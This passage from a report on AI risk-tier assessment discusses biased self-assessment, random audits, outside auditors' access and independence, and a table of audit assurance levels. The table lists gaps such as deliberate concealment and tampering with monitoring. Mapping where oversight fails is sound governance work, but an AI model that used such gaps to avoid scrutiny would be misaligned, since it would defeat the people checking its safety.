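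Estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when their loans moved to the new system, so the banks don't seem to have gone back and lowered them. The underestimation was worse for loans issued after the reform. Behn and colleagues think the new incentives made the banks' risk models less accurate. If so, a rule against lying wouldn't be enough, because a company's method can become biased through many small choices that each seem defensible.

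People also work backwards from an answer when no money is involved. One participant in the CVSS survey admitted to arbitrarily choosing "physical" as the route of attack because that produced the low score the weakness seemed to deserve. A detailed form can look objective even when it records a decision the assessor had already made.

Random audits are the main remedy, since teams can't predict which cases auditors will check, but the penalty has to be large enough to deter them. If the high tier's safeguards cost a team $100,000 and auditors check a tenth of the low tier, a team that cared only about money would choose the low tier unless getting caught cost it more than $1 million. Few companies would impose a penalty that large on their own staff, so companies should also audit more cases or pay for the safeguards from a central budget.

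As with the banks' interest rates, the company could compare the official estimate with figures that people produced for a different purpose. For example, a team that rates its chatbot as low-risk but has budgeted for ten extra complaints staff would need to explain the discrepancy. The company could also ask for a few estimates that don't affect any tier and see whether they are higher than the official ones.

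### What outside assessors can check

An outside assessor has less reason to want a low tier but can do little without access, as METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey showed.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, says outside assessors can confirm a developer's own work, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Confirmation can catch errors in calculation or reasoning, but rerunning a flawed test will reproduce its flawed result. Testing by different methods is therefore more valuable for checking tiers, especially when a deployment is near the boundary between two. It is also expensive, and suitable experts are scarce.

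*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends much more access than the Forum, which would give assessors only the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to internal risk assessments, incident reports, decision logs and staff, and to versions of the model without its safety guardrails, which show the worst that could happen if the guardrails failed. They think the auditor should draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. They also suggest sampling logs at random so that the company can't choose what the auditor sees.

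The two also disagree about independence. The Forum thinks a sufficiently separate team inside the company can do some of this work, whereas Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal teams independent enough to provide credible assurance. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company and require waiting periods for people who move between auditor and company. They also want to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors, since an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. Both groups have a stake in this, as the Forum represents the companies that auditors would examine, and many of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI or might be paid to. The record of other industries supports Brundage and colleagues on independence.

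They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which state how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of the model, some internal documents | Undisclosed systems, practice that differs from the documents, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
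| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper technical access, samples of logs, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, systems and decisions | Tampering with the monitoring itself, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

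In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought the two highest levels might become possible in 2027 if investment began soon.

An assurance level describes how thorough the audit was, not how dangerous the model is. When a company announces that independent experts found no evidence of danger in an AAL-1 audit, those experts may have been a small team that spent three weeks questioning the model and took most of the company's statements on trust.

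These levels are for developers of the most capable models, and a benefits office can't spend $300,000 on checking one drafting system. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a method closer to its needs. An assessor interviews everyone from managers to the people affected, then rates both how the organisation built the system and how well it works. They tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about it. They acknowledge that they have not established that a better process causes better outcomes. A good process rating is therefore some reassurance, but it isn't enough to justify a low tier.

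### Evidence to require before a low tier

A low tier excuses a deployment from safeguards, so the organisation that wants one should have to supply the evidence. A page may be enough for software that sorts invoices. For anything that affects people's health, income, housing or legal rights, a reasonable minimum would be:

1. A description of the exact version, purpose, users and scale, and of every safeguard the estimate assumes.
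2. Separate assessments by two people who haven't seen each other's answers, at least one of whom has no stake in the result. If they disagree, the higher tier applies until they have resolved the reason.
3. Those assessors' results on cases with known answers, including some high-risk ones.
4. A test of the most serious plausible failures without the high tier's safeguards.
5. An upper limit on the probability of serious harm that is below the cut-off, as well as a best estimate.
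6. The result of the latest random audit of the low tier, with the number of cases checked and the number found harmful. The new deployment must join the pool for the next one.
7. A way for affected people to report harm, and a named person who reads the reports.

Even good evidence goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want them to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. The same rule would suit a low tier. The organisation should reassess the deployment if:

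- the supplier changes the model, or somebody gives it new tools or data
- people start using it for a new purpose, or a more vulnerable group starts using it
- the number of users or decisions grows well beyond what the estimate assumed
- a safeguard disappears or performs worse than expected, for instance if caseworkers catch 30% of planted errors instead of 60%
- a similar system elsewhere causes serious harm, or somebody publishes a way around its protections
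- near misses rise sharply, or a random audit finds more harm in the low tier than the cut-off allows
- the assessment reaches its expiry date, which should be at most a year away and sooner for a model that changes every few months

If the trigger is a failed safeguard or a serious incident, the high tier's safeguards should apply while the reassessment is under way.
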